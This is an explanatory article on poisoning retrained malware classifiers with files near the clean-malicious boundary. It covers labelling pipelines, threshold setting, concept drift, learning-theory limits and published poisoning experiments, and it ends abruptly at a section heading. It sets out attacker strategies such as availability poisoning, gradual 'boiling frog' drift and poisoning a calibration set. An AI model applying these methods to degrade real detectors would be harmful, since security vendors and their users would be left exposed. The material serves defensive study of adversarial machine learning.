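# Degrading retrained malware classifiers with files near the clean-malicious boundary

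## How a malware classifier is trained, thresholded and retrained

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data, taking over a machine or encrypting files for ransom. Traditional antivirus products detect it by signature, comparing each file with a database of confirmed malicious samples, so they miss anything new. According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey by Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), machine learning spread through the field largely because it promised to catch malware that nobody had catalogued yet. A malware classifier is a statistical model fitted to a large collection of clean and malicious files, which it then uses to assign a score to each new file.

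Antivirus companies often retrain their classifiers on recent files because software changes. Some of those files come from outsiders, including malware authors. An attacker can therefore submit files close to the boundary between clean and malicious, hoping that each retraining shifts the boundary slightly until the product starts to quarantine ordinary installers and office tools. Whether this can work depends on how files enter the training set, who labels them and where the company sets the detection threshold.

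### From collection to release

When a new Windows program appears on the internet, a security company may receive it from its own product on a customer's machine (customer telemetry) or from another company under a sharing agreement. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes both routes. The program may also arrive through VirusTotal, a public service that accepts uploads and scans each one with about 70 antivirus products.

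None of these routes is complete or prompt. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026), who work at the security company CrowdStrike, say they know of samples that existed for months or years without reaching any such service. They also cite older work in which antivirus vendors saw a file up to 100 days before it reached VirusTotal.

Vendors keep the rest of the process private, but EMBER2024, a research dataset of 3.2 million files, is a reasonable stand-in because its makers published each step. Joyce and colleagues fetched VirusTotal's results for each file within a day of its first submission, and again at least 90 days later, because antivirus products update their verdicts. They labelled a file clean if no product flagged it in a re-scan at least 30 days after submission, and malicious if five or more products without known business ties flagged it. They discarded the files in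 between. These labels are convenient but imperfect, since the products often disagree and attackers can influence them.

Next comes the conversion of the file into numbers, called features. The EMBER2024 software does not run the program. It reads the file and produces 2,568 values, among them:

- the file's size and how random its bytes look;
- the fields of its header, which tell Windows how to load it;
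- counts for 76 text patterns, such as web addresses;
- details of its digital signature;
- any errors that came up while the software parsed it.

Joyce and colleagues then built a model by adding decision trees one after another over 500 rounds, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on 2,626,000 files from 52 weeks and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks.

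The model's output is a score, and somebody still has to turn the score into a verdict. The decision threshold is the score above which the product calls a file malicious. A vendor can set it with a trusted clean set, a collection of files known to be harmless: score them all, sort the scores, and put the threshold where only a tolerable share lies above it. A clean file above the threshold is a false positive, and the false-positive rate at a threshold t is

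false-positive rate(t) = (clean files scoring above t) / (all clean files).

The detection rate is the fraction of malware that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold t lowers both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Detection rates are therefore usually reported at a fixed false-positive rate. The EMBER2024 model had a detection rate of 94.48% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

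Retraining changes the scores, so a careful vendor resets the threshold before each release, which complicates the attack. If hostile training files push up the scores of ordinary software, false positives rise under the old threshold. The vendor can raise the threshold to hold false positives steady on the trusted clean set, but the classifier then misses malware that used to score just above the threshold and now falls below it. The adjustment also protects only software that resembles the trusted clean set, which may contain nothing like a small firm's in-house accounting tool.

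### Why vendors tolerate so few false positives

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms over one million clean files. At 1%, the rate at which researchers often report results, it raises 10,000. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

Because malware is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. If a company scans one million clean files and 1,000 malicious ones, a classifier that catches 95% of the malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate raises 950 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. At a 1% false-positive rate, fewer than one alarm in ten is correct.

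A product that deletes or quarantines a harmless program can stop somebody's work, and people who see enough wrong warnings stop reading them, a danger that *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares to the boy who cried wolf. In larger organisations, false alarms also take up the limited time of the analysts who review alerts. In the single-author preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the activity logs of a very large company and measured how many attacks each detection method found within a fixed allowance of false positives. Simple signature rules found 73% of the attacks with an allowance of 4,640 false positives a day, but only 1% with an allowance of 100. The rules were applied to log events rather than files, and the simulation was generous in other ways, but the same arithmetic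 applies to files, where a detector that raises too many false alarms is close to useless even if it misses little.

Attackers have good reason to cause false positives. If a classifier flags enough clean files, annoyed customers will loosen it or turn it off, even if it still detects malware well.

### Ageing and retraining

Concept drift is the change over time in what malware and clean software look like, which makes an old model less accurate. Researchers underestimated it for years because they commonly mixed files from all periods, then randomly chose some for training and tested on the rest. The model had therefore already trained on close relatives of the malware in the test.

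Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much this flattered the results. They set three rules for a fair test:

- every training file must be older than every test file;
- the clean and malicious files in each test period must come from the same dates, or the model may simply learn to tell old software from new;
- the share of malware in the test must match what users meet, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

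They then re-tested two well-known classifiers on 129,728 Android apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They report F1, a score that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct and reaches 1 for a perfect detector. The two classifiers had scored 0.91 and 0.83 on shuffled files, but scored 0.58 and 0.32 when the files were in time order. The proportion of malware in the data mattered just as much. The weaker classifier reached 0.96 on time-ordered files when 90% of both the training and test files were malicious, which is a higher proportion than any phone user encounters.

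More recent measurements also show that detectors get worse with age, though at different rates. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained standard models on the first two years. Their best early model had an F1 of 97.5 (on a scale to 100) on held-out apps from those same years, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 onward. These are averages, and scores varied widely from year to year. *Moirae* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that one older Android detector's accuracy fell from 92.46% in 2017 to 61.50% in 2021.

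In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware classifiers on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on files dated from 2019 to 2022. They set the threshold at a 1% false-positive rate for six of the models, but made no adjustment to the other 24, which classify each file by majority vote over pieces or altered copies of it. The best model's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.78. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, also started at 0.99 but fell to 0.52. The leading models' scores rose and fell from one four-month period to the next rather than declining steadily, and some of that movement may be an artefact of the data. Ponte and colleagues had to date files by their compiler timestamps, which Raff and Kapoor found often disagree with the date of first submission, in both clean and malicious programs. The newer files also came from a different collection.

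A classifier seems to lose little performance over a few weeks. The EMBER2024 model still performed well on files 1 to 12 weeks newer than its training data. It did worse on 2,709 files from malware families absent from training, although the size of the drop is hard to judge because clean files heavily outnumbered them in the test. A vendor that retrains monthly therefore benefits mostly by covering new families and avoiding the larger losses that build up over years.

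As the best early model aged in the LAMDA data, the share of malware it missed rose from under 2% to 64%, but its false-positive rate changed little, falling from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues think this is probably because clean apps behave more consistently over time. Clean software does change, though, and Canale found that a model can give very high scores to harmless programs built with development tools that were missing from its training data. A vendor who sees false positives rise therefore cannot assume that either an attack or drift is the cause.

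The extended *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. The original study had also shown that a classifier's boundary is sensitive to the make-up of the training set. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in training without changing any labels, the boundary moved toward the clean files, which is the effect an attacker would want. The classifier then caught more malware but also flagged more clean software.

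### Files near the boundary

A near-boundary file has a score close to the threshold at which the classifier switches from clean to malicious, so a small change in the model is enough to flip its verdict. A calculator that ships with Windows should score far from that threshold. Plenty of legitimate software probably scores closer to it, because it shares traits with malware for innocent reasons.

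Packed installers are the clearest example. Packing compresses or scrambles a program's contents. Legitimate developers use it to save space and protect code from copying, and malware authors use it to hide what their code does. Both uses leave random-looking bytes and odd file structure, which the EMBER2024 features record. Remote-administration tools let a technician control a computer from elsewhere, and many trojans give an attacker the same control without the owner's consent. Experts disagree about potentially unwanted programs, such as toolbars and adware bundled with free downloads, and only some vendors flag them.

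Research datasets mostly leave out such disputed files. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded the roughly 13% of apps in their source that one to three antivirus products had flagged, and Haque and colleagues excluded the same range of detections. Joyce and colleagues kept only files with no detections or at least five. This is reasonable because nobody can grade a classifier on files whose true nature is unknown. But the remaining clean files are uncontroversial, so false-positive rates measured on them probably understate the rates that users of more unusual software experience.

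How close a program falls to the boundary depends on the model and its training set. Canale trained models without any clean programs built with one common set of Microsoft development tools, then scored those programs. A MalConv model gave 18% of them a score above 0.999, well inside the malicious range. A decision-tree model that used structural features still caught 99.2% of malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Files that an attacker prepares to fall near one product's boundary may therefore score quite differently in another.

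### What a hostile file does to the model

An attacker can change a file's appearance, but the file's effect on the next model depends just as much on the label it receives. There are four combinations of appearance and label to distinguish.

| File | Label | Is the label correct? | Likely effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware made to look clean | Malicious | Yes | Clean software with the same traits scores higher |
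| Clean file made to look malicious | Malicious | No | Clean software that shares the file's contents scores higher |
| Clean file made to look malicious | Clean | Yes | Malware with the same traits scores lower |
| Malware | Clean | No | Similar malware scores lower |

Disguised malware with a correct label is difficult for a defender to handle because every step of the process has worked as intended. If the attacker has filled the file with traits of ordinary programs, the training procedure has few other traits to distinguish it from them, and may raise the scores of those programs as well.

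The effect of a harmless file made to look malicious depends on how antivirus products label it. If they label it malicious, training on it helps push the classifier towards flagging clean software. If they label it clean, it makes the classifier more lenient, so an attacker who wants false positives can end up with fewer of them.

Malware sometimes gets a clean label by accident. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. A vendor that trusted the first scan would have trained its model with all of them labeled clean.

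If somebody submits the files on purpose, all four are forms of poisoning, which means influencing a model through its training data. Researchers call it clean-label poisoning when the labels are correct. "Clean" refers to the label, and the file itself may well be malware. Defamation poisoning aims to have clean software classified as malicious.

Evasion, unlike poisoning, leaves the model and its verdicts on other files unchanged. The attacker alters a piece of malware until the model classifies it as clean, while keeping the malware functional. Much of the research on attacking malware classifiers concerns evasion, but a high success rate there is weak evidence that poisoning would work, because a poisoner's files must get through collection and labelling and then influence training despite millions of other files.

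Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack makes the detector miss chosen malware or block one chosen program, but otherwise leaves it working so that nobody notices. An availability attack makes the detector too unreliable to use. Using near-boundary files to raise false positives across ordinary software is an availability attack, and its success is easy to notice because customers complain.

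### Three conditions for the attack

The vendor must first collect the attacker's file. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assume that vendors take recent samples from sharing platforms to which anyone can upload, and that there are too many samples to inspect each one closely. An uploaded file may still not be selected for training. Joyce and colleagues skipped any file that nearly duplicated one they had already picked that week, and drew the rest at random up to a weekly quota, which was 15,000 for malicious 32-bit Windows programs. Under such rules, a thousand slight variants of one file might add only one file to the training set, or none.

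The file must then get a label that pushes the boundary in the intended direction. This can be difficult because a file with an uncertain score from the classifier may also get mixed verdicts from the antivirus products that label it, and a pipeline like that of EMBER2024 discards a file with one to four detections. The attacker needs a file that the model scores as uncertain but that still gets a clear label. Disguised malware can meet both conditions if the labeller has better evidence than the model, for instance from running the file or from a human analyst. Some systems instead train on labels that the model itself assigns (pseudo-labels), and there an uncertain score can turn directly into a wrong label.

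Finally, the update must give the file enough weight to affect the model. The poisoning ratio is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied. Five hundred hostile files among the 2,626,000 in the EMBER2024 training set would make a ratio of about 0.02%, which is unlikely to move the boundary for ordinary software in general. Many updates are much more selective, though. Yang and colleagues use a second model to pick out the files that differ most from the old training data. Analysts check at most a fixed number of these (500 in most of the experiments), and the checked files go into the next round of training. An attacker who placed 50 files among the 500 would control a tenth of the new material. In active learning, the model chooses which files humans label, and it often chooses those it is least sure of, which by definition include files near the boundary.

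Yang and colleagues added a hidden marker to clean files so that malware carrying the same marker would later pass. To isolate the effect, they let the attacker supply every file in the update. Their set-up makes the delivery route plausible, but the attack differs from the one discussed here and provides no evidence that near-boundary files can raise false positives across ordinary software.

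## What learning theory says about moving the boundary with borderline files

If a vendor collects an attacker's file and gives it the label the attacker wanted, the training procedure determines how much the file changes the next model. Most procedures learn little from files that the model already classifies with confidence, so files near the boundary have a disproportionate effect on the model. How far they can move the boundary over many rounds of retraining depends mainly on how much genuine malware the vendor keeps collecting alongside them. The remaining harm depends on whether the vendor resets the threshold.

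### Why borderline files carry weight

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. Let f(x) be the score of a file x, with the boundary at zero and positive scores meaning malicious. Let the label y be +1 for malicious and −1 for clean. The product y·f(x) is positive when the score agrees with the label, and large when it agrees confidently. Two common losses are

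hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as the score changes. Its size, referred to below as the pull, determines how strongly a file affects the model during training. Under hinge loss, the pull is 1 when y·f(x) is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. Under logistic loss, the pull is 1/(1 + e^(y·f(x))), which decreases smoothly as y·f(x) increases.

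| How the score fits the label | y·f(x) | Pull, hinge loss | Pull, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | −5 | 1 | 0.993 |
| On the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, moderately confident | 2 | 0 | 0.119 |
| Correct, very confident | 5 | 0 | 0.007 |

Under logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the score is about 75 times as large for a file on the boundary as for one the model classifies correctly with a score of 5. It is nearly twice as large again for a file the model gets confidently wrong, so a flagrantly mislabelled file is more effective if the attacker can obtain the false label. A borderline file still has at least half the maximum gradient, and a careful analyst may agree with its label.

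The direction in which a borderline file moves the boundary depends only on its label, even if the label is wrong. A file labelled malicious moves the boundary towards clean software, and a file labelled clean moves it towards malware.

How far the effect spreads depends on shared features. In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, one training step on a file x labelled malicious changes the score of another file z by

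change in score of z = step size × pull × (x·z)

where x·z multiplies the two files' features pair by pair and adds up the results. If the files have nothing in common, the product is zero and z keeps its score. An attacker who wants to harm ordinary software therefore needs files that contain a lot of what ordinary software contains. Legitimate files also pull back. If ten packed installers labelled clean have the same features as ten hostile files labelled malicious, their pulls cancel at a score of zero.

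The figure of 0.5 applies only at a score of zero, where a logistic model considers a file equally likely to be clean or malicious. A vendor that tolerates very few false positives may set its threshold much higher, say at a predicted probability of 99%. A file at that threshold has a pull of 0.01 if it is labeled malicious and 0.99 if it is labeled clean. Against such a vendor, an attacker seeking false positives would do better with files somewhat below the threshold.

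Support vector machines (SVMs) are the most extreme case of this uneven weighting. An SVM uses hinge loss and separates two classes with as wide a gap as it can, called the margin. Training points on the correct side and beyond the margin have zero weight, so a vendor could delete them without changing the model. Points on the edge of the margin have some weight, and points inside it or on the wrong side have the maximum. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) bases its attack on this weighting.

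Biggio and colleagues used this structure to search for the most harmful point to add to a training set. They copied a point from one class, flipped its label, and moved it step by step in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate set of examples. In their main test, they trained each SVM on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits. Adding one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show, much more than flipping the label alone did. The changes made the image look somewhat like both digits. For instance, a 7 labelled as a 1 acquired a straighter lower stroke.

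A blend of two digits would probably lie near the boundary, so the result may be relevant to borderline files. But the image started with a false label, it made up about 1% of a tiny training set, and the attacker knew all the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists classifiers retrained on data collected during use among the attack's possible targets, especially when people label little or none of that data.

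Biggio and colleagues also found that more extreme points can do more damage. For a linear SVM, the possible error had no upper limit as the point moved away, because a point's effect on the model scales with its feature values. On artificial data, their search ended at the corner of the region they had limited it to. A vendor can remove such points fairly easily, though, because a file with very unusual feature values has few neighbours. A borderline file may sit among packed installers and remote-administration tools, and a filter that removed it would often remove them too.

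### A one-dimensional example

A much simpler classifier shows what happens when the attacker keeps adjusting to a moving boundary. Suppose each file has a single score. Clean scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and malware scores follow the same curve centred on 6. The vendor puts the threshold halfway between the average clean score and the average score of the files labelled malicious. The clean average stays at 0, so the threshold is half the malicious average. It starts at 3.00, where the false-positive rate is 0.135%.

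In each round of retraining, the attacker supplies a share q of the files labelled malicious and places all of them exactly at the current threshold t. The rest are fresh, genuine malware with an average score of 6. The next threshold is

new t = ½ × [6(1 − q) + q·t] = 3(1 − q) + q·t/2

With q = 0.3, the threshold goes from 3.00 to 2.55, then 2.48, then 2.47, and there it stays. Setting the new threshold equal to the old one gives the value at which it settles:

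final t = 3(1 − q) / (1 − q/2)

Most of the damage comes in the first round. After that, each shift is q/2 times the size of the one before, because the threshold's movement only slightly changes where the attacker can place the next files.

| Attacker's share of malicious-labelled files | Threshold settles at | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.135% |
| 1% | 2.98 | 0.14% |
| 10% | 2.84 | 0.22% |
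| 30% | 2.47 | 0.67% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 90% | 0.55 | 29% |

At a share of 1%, hardly anything changes. At 30%, false alarms rise fivefold while the detection rate rises slightly, from 99.87% to 99.98%, so a vendor that watched only its detection rate would think the model had improved.

The outcome is different if genuine malware stops entering the calculation. Suppose that the vendor keeps the old malicious average and updates it each round, giving a weight of 0.9 to the old value and 0.1 to the new files, all of which come from the attacker. The new files score t, which is half the old average, so

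new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × ½ × old average = 0.95 × old average

The threshold now shrinks by 5% every round. After ten rounds it is 1.80 and the false-positive rate is 3.6%. After twenty, the threshold is 1.08 and the rate is 14%. The threshold keeps falling towards 0, where the detector would flag half of all clean files.

The moving average's weight of 0.1 affects only how fast the threshold drifts. If the attacker supplies a share q of each update and genuine malware makes up the rest, the threshold settles at the same value as in the table, whatever the weight. The drift is unlimited only because every new file is hostile. Few vendors would retrain on hostile files alone, though small, selective updates make it easier for an attacker to supply a high share of the files.

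This classifier gives every file equal weight in its averages, so the example shows the feedback between the attacker and the threshold but not the extra weight of borderline files. Lower-scoring files would do more damage here. If the attacker placed the 30% at a score of 0, in the middle of the clean software, the threshold would fall to 2.10 and the false-positive rate would rise to 1.8%. However, it would be hard to get a file that looks like an average clean program labeled as malicious.

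### What resetting the threshold repairs

So far the vendor has accepted whatever threshold training produced. In the one-dimensional example, resetting the threshold on a trusted clean set after every round completely undoes the harm, because poisoning moved the threshold but did not change how the scores rank the files. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09 both before and after the attack, and the detector catches 99.8% of malware.

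Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about evasion in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They argue that a slight adjustment of the threshold easily catches malware that only just crosses the boundary.

Real classifiers use thousands of features, and poisoning can change how the model weighs one against another. In a simple example with two features, clean files average (0, 0) and malware averages (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 on each feature and no correlation between them. The classifier draws a line from the clean average to the malicious average and scores each file by how far along that line it lies. Before poisoning, only the first feature affects the score, because the second has the same average in both classes. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier catches 81.9% of malware.

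The attacker now supplies 30% of the malicious class, all placed at (2, 4). On the first feature these files are exactly halfway between clean software and malware, so they lie on the original midpoint boundary. On the second they are far from both. The average of the malicious class becomes

0.7 × (4, 0) + 0.3 × (2, 4) = (3.4, 1.2)

The scoring line tilts by about 19 degrees, and the useless second feature now has about a third as much weight as the first. The vendor resets the threshold to restore the 0.1% false-positive rate on the trusted clean set. Detection falls to 75.2%, so the classifier misses about a quarter of malware, up from less than a fifth. Changing the threshold again can recover the lost detection only by allowing more false positives, because the scores now separate the classes less well.

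Software missing from the trusted clean set gets less protection. Suppose a small group of harmless in-house tools has an average position of (0, 3), which is unusual on the second feature but otherwise ordinary. The original classifier did not use that feature, so it flagged 0.1% of the tools. After the attack and the reset, the classifier flags 1.8% of them. It still flags exactly 0.1% of the trusted clean set, so the vendor would not notice the problem until the tools' owners complained.

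Both effects rely on a large share of fairly conspicuous files. Only about one genuine malicious file in 22,000 would lie as far from the malware average as (2, 4), so a filter for unusual files should flag the attacker's files when they put 30% of the class there. If the attacker uses (2, 2), where about one malicious file in 55 is at least as far out, detection falls only to 80.2%. If the attacker keeps (2, 4) but supplies 10% of the class, detection falls to 81.3%.

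### How much corruption any learner can tolerate

The examples use particular classifiers, but a theoretical result limits how well even a better one could resist. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked what share of bad training examples a learning method could withstand with unlimited data and computing time. In their model, the learner can request examples of either class. Most requests return a genuine example, but with a fixed probability β an adversary supplies the example instead. The adversary knows the correct classifications, the distribution of examples and the learner's internal state.

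They proved that, for almost any useful set of possible classification rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε on both classes if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

In malware terms, the proof uses two borderline programs, P and Q, whose labels are disputed, and two possible worlds. In one world P is malicious and Q is clean, and in the other the reverse. In each world, the malicious program makes up a share ε of genuine malware, and the clean one makes up a share ε of genuine clean software. All other programs are the same in both worlds.

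When the learner draws a malware example, the adversary supplies whichever of P and Q is clean. If P is malicious, the learner's malware sample then contains P with probability (1 − β)ε and Q with probability β. If Q is malicious, the two probabilities are swapped. The samples in the two cases are identical when β = (1 − β)ε, or equivalently β = ε/(1 + ε). When the learner draws a clean example, the adversary does the same with whichever file is malicious. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess about P or Q gives it an error rate of at least ε.

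For an error rate of 10%, the limit on the share of bad examples is about 9%. For 0.1%, it is just under 0.1%, or about 2,600 files in a training set the size of EMBER2024's, which one determined uploader could conceivably supply. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* repeats that the limit holds for any number of training examples, so more data would not help. Just below the limit, learning is possible but takes many examples. The learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ of them, where ε is the error rate, Δ is the gap between the limit and the actual share of bad examples, and d measures how flexible the set of rules is.

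This result limits what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. The proof chooses the least favorable mix of programs, in which the disputed ones are just common enough to matter, and real software may be much easier to learn from. Kearns and Li also showed that, for the finite sets of rules they studied, a learner with enough data succeeds if it finds a rule that disagrees with as few training examples as possible and bad examples make up less than ε/4 of the training data. Finding that rule may take impractically long.

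The proof also depends on false labels, because the adversary has to present a clean program as malware or malware as clean. The impossibility result is therefore relevant to attacks that get a harmless file mislabelled, but it does not directly cover disguised malware that everyone labels correctly.

Kearns and Li contrast their limit, which applies when an adversary chooses the errors, with earlier work by Angluin and Laird, who showed that some kinds of rule can be learned even when nearly half the labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. Ordinary labelling mistakes spread across a large training set are therefore far less worrying than the same number concentrated on files near the boundary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares Kearns and Li's adversary with one that can also choose which genuine examples to replace.

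### Drift in detectors that update themselves

Kearns and Li considered a single round of learning. Retraining gives an attacker many rounds, and each new model determines which files lie near the boundary in the next round. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such an attack can move the boundary of a very simple detector of unusual network traffic.

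The detector represents normal traffic by its average position, the centroid, and raises an alarm for any point more than a fixed distance r away. It starts from harmless data and updates the centroid with each new point it accepts. The attacker knows the detector's state at all times and wants it to accept one particular attack that lies outside the accepted region. Kloft and Laskov proved that the best poisoning point sits exactly on the edge of the region, in the direction of the attack. This is the clearest theoretical case for near-boundary poisoning, and it arises because the detector never trains on points outside the region.

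How far the centroid can move depends on how much old data the detector keeps and how much of the new data comes from the attacker. In the table, n is the number of points in the average, i is the number of poisoning points added so far, and distances are in multiples of r.

| Old data | Attacker's share of new data | Distance the centroid moves |
|---|---|---|
| The detector keeps everything | All of it | At most ln(1 + i/n) |
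| The detector discards old data as new data arrives | All of it | i/n |
| The detector discards old data as new data arrives | A share ν | On average, at most ν/(1 − ν) |

If the detector keeps every point, the attack becomes steadily harder because each new point is a smaller share of the data. Moving the centroid by three times r then takes at least 19 times as many hostile points as the detector started with. If the detector discards old points as it adds new ones, the same shift takes only three times the starting number, and the centroid keeps drifting at the same rate as long as the attack continues. But a detector must discard old points to follow changes in normal traffic, so keeping them all as a defense defeats the purpose of retraining.

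The last row of the table matches the one-dimensional example. When every update includes genuine data, that data pulls the centroid back and the attack stalls, however long it runs. An attacker who controls 10% of the new data can move the centroid by an average of 0.11 times r, and one who controls 30% can move it by an average of 0.43 times r.

That result assumes that the detector always accepts genuine traffic, which stops being true as the accepted region moves away from it. The detector then rejects some harmless points, the attacker's share of the accepted data grows, and the drift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector that returns to a safe state and suspends updates if its false-positive rate exceeds a limit α. The average movement is then at most

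(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a 10% share and a limit of 0.5%, this comes to 0.117 times r, barely more than before.

They tested the theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 types of attack. For each type, they calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to control, which ranged from about 5.5% to 15%. For one attack the predicted share was 15.2%, and in simulation that attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. The required shares are low because the attacks started less than a fifth of r outside the accepted region.

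This analysis concerns attacks that get a malicious request accepted. False positives occur only as a side effect, when harmless traffic falls outside the moved region. The same mathematics would apply to a detector that represented malware by a centroid and flagged everything nearby, but the attacker would then move the region over clean software. Antivirus classifiers generally do not work that way, so the bounds show which conditions matter but do not predict how any product would behave.

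Kloft and Laskov keep the threshold r fixed in their analysis and assume that a person adjusts it by hand after looking at false alarms. They warn that if the detector set r automatically, an attacker could poison r as well. An anti-malware vendor that recalibrates its threshold on recently collected "clean" files has the same weakness. High-scoring files with clean labels would push the threshold up and let more malware through, so outsiders must not be able to add files to the calibration set.

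Gradual poisoning can also work against a more complicated detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies one that watches traffic across a whole network. The detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and raises an alarm when traffic does not fit them. The attacker adds junk traffic to one route, which shifts the patterns so that a later flood on the same route looks normal.

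An extended abstract by the same group, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), gives results for data from Abilene, an American research network. The detector normally missed 4% of attacks, but it missed 24% when the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the affected links for one week. In a slower version called Boiling Frog, the attacker raised the volume by only 5% from week to week, and each retraining made the next increase look more normal. After three weeks, the attacker had a 50% chance of escaping detection.

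Rubinstein and colleagues also measured missed attacks, and left strategies for raising the false-positive rate to future work. Their result supports the idea that small steps can add up across retraining, but it is not evidence that those steps would lead to false alarms on ordinary software.

### What the models leave out

All these models let the attacker choose a point and add it to the training data. It is harder to make a program that matches a chosen point, because its features depend on one another. Changing one feature may change several others or stop the program from working. Kloft and Laskov had this problem even with web requests, which are much simpler than Windows programs. Many of the best points according to their theory matched no possible request, so they approximated them by joining pieces of existing requests. The joined requests could be very long, which made them conspicuous,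 and the centroid moved about half as fast as the simple theory predicted.

The attacker also needs to know where the boundary is. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the exact model throughout the attack, which is plausible for a network detector whose traffic the attacker can observe. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training data, but they call this generally unrealistic and suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. An attacker who did so might misjudge where a commercial product's boundary is.

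These models also mostly leave out how files get labeled. Kloft and Laskov's detector treats every accepted point as normal, and Kearns and Li's adversary can choose any label. The worked examples above assume that every hostile file is labeled malicious. In a pipeline that discards files with mixed verdicts, the attacker's effective share of the training data would be smaller, possibly zero.

Kloft and Laskov also assume that the average of genuine traffic never moves, and the worked examples keep clean software fixed in the same way. In practice, new legitimate programs would pull the boundary back wherever they resemble the hostile files, but only if they are in the training data with clean labels.

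The biggest gap between the theory and the EMBER2024 classifier is probably the type of model. The theory deals mainly with straight boundaries and single centroids, where one shift affects everything. The EMBER2024 classifier consists of decision trees, each of which sorts files into many small groups, called leaves, and adjusts each leaf's score separately. When such a model uses logistic loss, borderline files still have the pulls given earlier, but within any one tree a hostile file can directly change only the scores of files in its own leaf. If a leaf contains 30 hostile files labelled malicious and 300 legitimate installers labelled clean, the adjustment will still move the leaf's score towards clean. The attacker needs to outnumber clean software in each leaf, which is easiest where the vendor has collected few clean examples.

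## Laboratory experiments that add crafted samples to the training set

Few experiments have measured whether crafted training files make a malware classifier flag ordinary software; most measure how much malware it then misses. The clearest demonstration of false positives comes from an attack on email classification, which worked even though the training messages were correctly labeled.

### Spam filled with ordinary words

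*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who supplied a small share of a spam filter's training mail could make it reject legitimate messages. The Bayesian filter estimated from past mail how strongly each word indicated spam, then combined the estimates for the words in a new message. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions of the attack. In the first, the spammer fills spam with many dictionary words, and the filter learns to treat them all as signs of spam. In the second, the spammer writes spam that resembles a particular legitimate email, so that the filter blocks that email when it arrives.

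A simplified filter shows why a small share can be enough. Let s be the share of spam that contains a word and h the share of legitimate mail that contains it, and score the word by

word score = s / (s + h)

Suppose that the attacker's messages contain every word in the dictionary.

| Word | In legitimate mail | In genuine spam | Score before | Attacker sends 1% of spam | Attacker sends 10% of spam |
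|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 8% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Rare | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

A common word and a rare word can start out as equally good signs of legitimate mail. An attacker who controls 1% of the spam hardly affects the common word but turns the rare one into a sign of spam, because so few legitimate messages contain it. Mail full of surnames, part numbers or technical terms would be the first to be misclassified. The equivalent in malware detection is unusual software with few similar programs in the training set. A trusted clean set is likely to miss these programs too.

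The attack is harder to carry out with programs, which can break when modified, than with email, where a spammer can add any word to a message. The spammer also didn't need to place messages near the filter's boundary, so the result is evidence that defamation poisoning can work with correct labels, but not that files near the boundary are especially useful for it.

An attack on Malheur, a tool that groups malware by behaviour, comes closer to the near-boundary idea. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) summarises the experiment, in which a team led by Biggio added samples that bridged the gaps between groups. When these made up 5% of the data, Malheur merged all 40 groups into one. But Malheur works without labels and compares malware only with other malware, so the experiment included no clean files that could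 be misclassified.

### Moving the boundary around one app

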